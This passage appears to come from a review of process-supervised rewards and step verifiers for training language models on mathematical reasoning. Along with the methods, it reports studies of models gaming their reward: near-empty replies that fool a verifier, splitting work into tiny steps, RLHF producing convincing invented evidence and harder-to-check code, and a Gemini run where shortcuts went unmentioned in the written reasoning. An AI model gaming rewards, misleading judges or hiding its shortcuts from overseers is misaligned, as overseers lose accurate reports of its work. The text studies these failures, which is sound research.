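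These scores also come from the best version saved during each run. When Cheng and colleagues trained on step scores alone for longer, the model learned to cheat even under the minimum rule. From about round 270, the step scores rose while the share of right answers fell sharply, because the model had begun to reply with "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or with nothing at all. The verifier reads from left to right, so it scored these harmless openings highly without taking into account that no solution followed. Including final answers for a tenth of the problems was enough to prevent these replies. In another experiment, a badly chosen baseline penalised solutions with more steps, and the model put everything into one very long step. *VeriGate* (2026) gives the same general warning about relying on step scores as the main reward.

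The minimum rule protects against overcrediting but does little to credit the sound steps. In the lamp argument, it gives "the lamps cost £600" the same low return as "20 lamps remain" because the mistake comes later in the same attempt, so training would discourage both.

### Rewarding the correct opening of a failed attempt

Liu and colleagues, who found that most wrong solutions begin with correct steps, designed a method to keep those steps. The model numbers its steps, and training proceeds as follows:

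1. The model writes several solutions to a problem, and a program checks the final answers.
2. Every part of a solution with a right answer gets a credit of 1.
3. In a solution with a wrong answer, a verifier looks for the first step that scores below 0.8. The steps before it get a credit of 0.5, and the rest get 0.
4. The method subtracts the average credit of the group of solutions. Positive results make a step more likely, and negative ones make it less likely.

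Suppose the model attempts the lamp problem twice. One attempt reaches the right profit of £250 and has an average credit of 1. The other is the lamp argument, which has six steps of equal length and an average credit of 0.5 × 2/6, or 0.17. The group average is therefore 0.58.

| Part of the attempts | Rewarding final answers only | Rewarding the correct opening too |
|---|---|---|
| The right solution | +0.50 | +0.42 |
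| Lamp argument, steps 1 and 2 | −0.50 | −0.08 |
| Lamp argument, steps 3 to 6 | −0.50 | −0.58 |

Training still discourages steps 1 and 2 slightly. For models that already reason well, Liu and colleagues recommend raising such negative values to zero. If both attempts had been the lamp argument, rewards for final answers would have taught the model nothing, while the new method would give +0.33 to steps 1 and 2 and −0.17 to the others. Liu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised problem with H steps and very few correct paths, the number of attempts needed grows roughly as 2ᴴ/H when learning from final answers, but roughly as H with their method.

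The first version of the reward credited all the text before the first error, so the model learned to split its work into many tiny steps. Much of a large faulty step then counted as several small correct ones. Liu and colleagues mostly closed this loophole by withholding credit from the end of the correct opening, over a length equal to that of the question. In an argument as short as the lamp example, that could remove credit from both sound steps.

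The table gives average percentage scores on eight mathematics tests. In the middle column, the reward for a whole solution combines its average step score with whether the answer was right.

| Model | Final answers only | Average step score mixed in | Correct opening rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6 | 35.2 | 38.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 42.9 | 39.8 | 44.8 |

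The gains are small but consistent across the three models, though other methods did better on a few tests. Using the same verifier's average step score made results worse than ignoring the steps. The method that produced the gains used the verifier only to locate the first error, which is what Liu and colleagues say such verifiers do best.

This method comes close to what an overseer wants. It credits correct steps while a separate check rejects the conclusion, but that check needs a known answer. The method also does not check solutions with right answers for errors, so it rewards any faulty steps in them, as outcome supervision does.

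### Scoring each step given the ones before it

Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, take a different approach, called conditional reward modelling. Their verifier estimates h(t), the probability that step t is the first to put a solution beyond recovery, given that all the earlier steps were fine. The probability that a solution with T steps never goes wrong is then

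S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)).

This formula holds even when mistakes are not independent, because each factor takes the earlier steps into account. The reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)), so the rewards add up to log S(T).

Suppose the verifier gives the faulty subtraction in the lamp argument h = 0.9 and each of the other five steps h = 0.05. The subtraction earns −2.30 and each other step earns −0.05. The whole argument has a 0.95⁵ × 0.1, or 8%, chance of being right. No reward can be positive, so extra steps can never raise the total, and each step of padding lowers it slightly. This fixes the main fault of ordinary sums while still counting every step's score, not just the lowest.

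In principle, the overseer can also use the two numbers to answer its two questions about a step such as "they bring in £200". The step's own reward is close to zero because the step is correct if the earlier steps are. The running probability S(4) is 9% because one of those earlier steps is wrong. In practice, the training labels identify only the first error, so values of h after that error are not guaranteed to have this meaning. Zhang and colleagues also treat any solution with a right answer as free of errors, so the verifier can learn to approve bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

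When choosing among 128 candidate solutions per problem, the method picked a right answer 56.6% of the time on one test, compared with 54.6% for an ordinary step-level verifier and 49.2% for an outcome-supervised one. Labels for the first wrong step were essential to this result. Without any, the method scored 38.2%, and with labels for a tenth of the flawed solutions it scored 47.6%.

The differences were larger in reinforcement learning without rewards for final answers. Averaged over six tests, models scored 48.5% with the conditional rewards, 42.2% with Cheng and colleagues' minimum rule and 36.9% with an ordinary verifier. A model rewarded only for right final answers scored 43.7%. Under the ordinary verifier, rewards rose while accuracy fell, and the model filled its solutions with repeated text. This did not happen with the conditional rewards in the runs Zhang and colleagues show.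 Some of the six tests are small. The conditional rewards' largest lead over the minimum rule, 43.3% to 26.6%, is a difference of five problems out of 30, and adding rewards for right final answers lowered their score on that test to 33.3%.

### Which verifier mistakes matter most

A verifier can accept a wrong step or reject a right one. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues argue in *OC-PRM* that in best-of-N selection, false acceptances limit the quality of the chosen solutions, however many candidates the model writes. False rejections mainly mean that the model has to write more candidates before the verifier accepts a good one.

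A simplified case shows why. Let p be the share of candidates that are right, a the share of right candidates that the verifier accepts, and b the share of wrong ones that it accepts. If the overseer takes an accepted candidate at random, the chance that it is right is

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

N does not appear in this formula. Having more candidates makes the verifier more likely to accept at least one, but it doesn't make the accepted one more likely to be right. The table assumes that 30% of candidates are right.

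| Right solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Chosen solution is right | Candidates needed per acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 79% | 2.9 |
| 80% | 10% | 77% | 3.2 |
| 90% | 20% | 66% | 2.4 |
| 50% | 0% | 100% | 6.7 |

Increasing false rejections by ten points lowers quality by two points, while the same increase in false acceptances lowers it by 13. A verifier that rejects half of all good solutions but never accepts a bad one is slow but safe. If the verifier accepts some wrong solutions, however, rejecting more right ones also lowers the maximum achievable quality.

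In practice, selection usually takes the highest-scoring candidate. A larger pool can then make results worse, because it is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly. On the easiest fifth of their problems, Lightman and colleagues' outcome-supervised verifier did slightly worse as the number of candidates grew. Their process-supervised verifier did not, but it also missed some errors. In one problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The verifier accepted a solution that put the probability of their exchanging balls of the same colour at 1/6. The solution counted five ways for this to happen, but Bob has two balls of that colour to choose from, so the right answer is 1/3.

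To reduce false acceptances, Agrawal and colleagues pair correct steps with matching incorrect ones and train the verifier to tell them apart. They also add more incorrect examples and increase the difficulty gradually. They report far fewer false acceptances on PRMBench and better results in best-of-N selection. Their argument supports using a strict verifier when an overseer needs only one good solution. It applies less well to crediting steps in training, where the model learns to avoid correct steps that the verifier rejects.

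### Does training for approval make models more misleading?

Training rewards a model when the verifier accepts its mistakes, which pushes the model toward mistakes the verifier misses. The same could happen when the judges are people.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, usually through a *reward model* that imitates their ratings. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program. People then had three minutes to judge an answer with the passage in front of them, or ten minutes to judge a program that they could run.

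The researchers tried two reward models for the questions. One imitated judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other imitated general preferences between chatbot replies. For the programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. The table shows how often people accepted wrong answers.

| Task and reward | Before training | After training |
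|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved. After training, their arguments for wrong answers contained more convincing invented evidence and fewer contradictions. Their wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test that the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The untrained model's attempt was easier to read and passed 58.3% of the full set, but it often failed the evaluator's first test. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the models became more accurate and misled people far less.

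Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll challenged this evidence in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026). They examined the code and found that, in the question task, the training program had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to determine the answer. The reward models were not given the passages, so they could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The model therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and there was almost nothing left for it to learn except persuasion. The program had also cut off about a third of the programming problems, and it limited solutions to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code.

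Fluri, Chandna and Carroll repeated the training for the general reward model with full passages, a newer model and other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they saw no sign that the model was exploiting the reward. When they shortened the passages again and hid them from the reward model, but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, as expected, and they still saw no sign of exploitation. So the missing text explains why the original model failed to improve, but may not fully explain why it exploited the reward. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. The original paper's first author told them that the limited information was deliberate, because judges in earlier research had not seen the whole passage either. They reply that those judges had other help.

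The human results are still valid measurements, because people did accept more of the wrong answers after training. The dispute is about whether ordinary RLHF would have the same effect, and the critique gives good reason to doubt effects of this size. The critics don't doubt that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead. The flawed setup is also informative, because a reward model without the passage is in the same position as Ought's judges, who saw a quote without the review. Rewarding a model for satisfying a judge that lacks the source text gives the model little incentive to be right.

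### Training models to write checkable solutions

Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, tried to make solutions easier to check. They used primary-school mathematics problems with known answers and repeated three stages:

1. A small verifier learns to predict whether a solution is correct.
2. A "helpful" prover earns rewards for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and a "sneaky" prover earns rewards for incorrect solutions that the verifier accepts.
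3. The verifier trains again, with the new solutions included.

A sneaky prover might write an argument like the lamp one, with one bad subtraction among correct calculations. The verifier has to learn that the correct calculations are no reason to accept the answer.

During training, the helpful prover became more accurate and the verifier became harder to fool. People with limited time also became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, although the provers had trained only against a model. Training for right answers alone, by contrast, could make solutions harder to check. However, the method also produces a model that is good at misleading people, who became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions. Because the rewards depend on known answers, the method also doesn't directly cover questions nobody can answer yet.

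### Penalising what a model writes

Uesato and colleagues give a safety argument for rewarding steps. An assistant rewarded for its users' overall satisfaction could earn more reward by steering them towards preferences that are easier to satisfy. If people instead rate each action when it happens, later changes in the users' preferences don't increase the reward for that action. But Uesato and colleagues caution that a model's written steps may not match the reasoning inside it.

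A training accident at Google shows why that matters. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026) describes a run in which developers accidentally let a penalty for taking shortcuts apply to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who read only the reasoning would have overestimated the improvement. Google cites the case to explain why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

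This was a single accidental run, and it penalized shortcuts, not incorrect steps. Step rewards could still have a similar effect. A verifier would probably give a low score to "I can't prove this, so I'll assume it", and a model can avoid that score by finding a proof or leaving the sentence out. Developers could score only the finished solution, not the reasoning before it. The verifier would then find it harder to notice an omission there, but an overseer might still find the admission in the reasoning.
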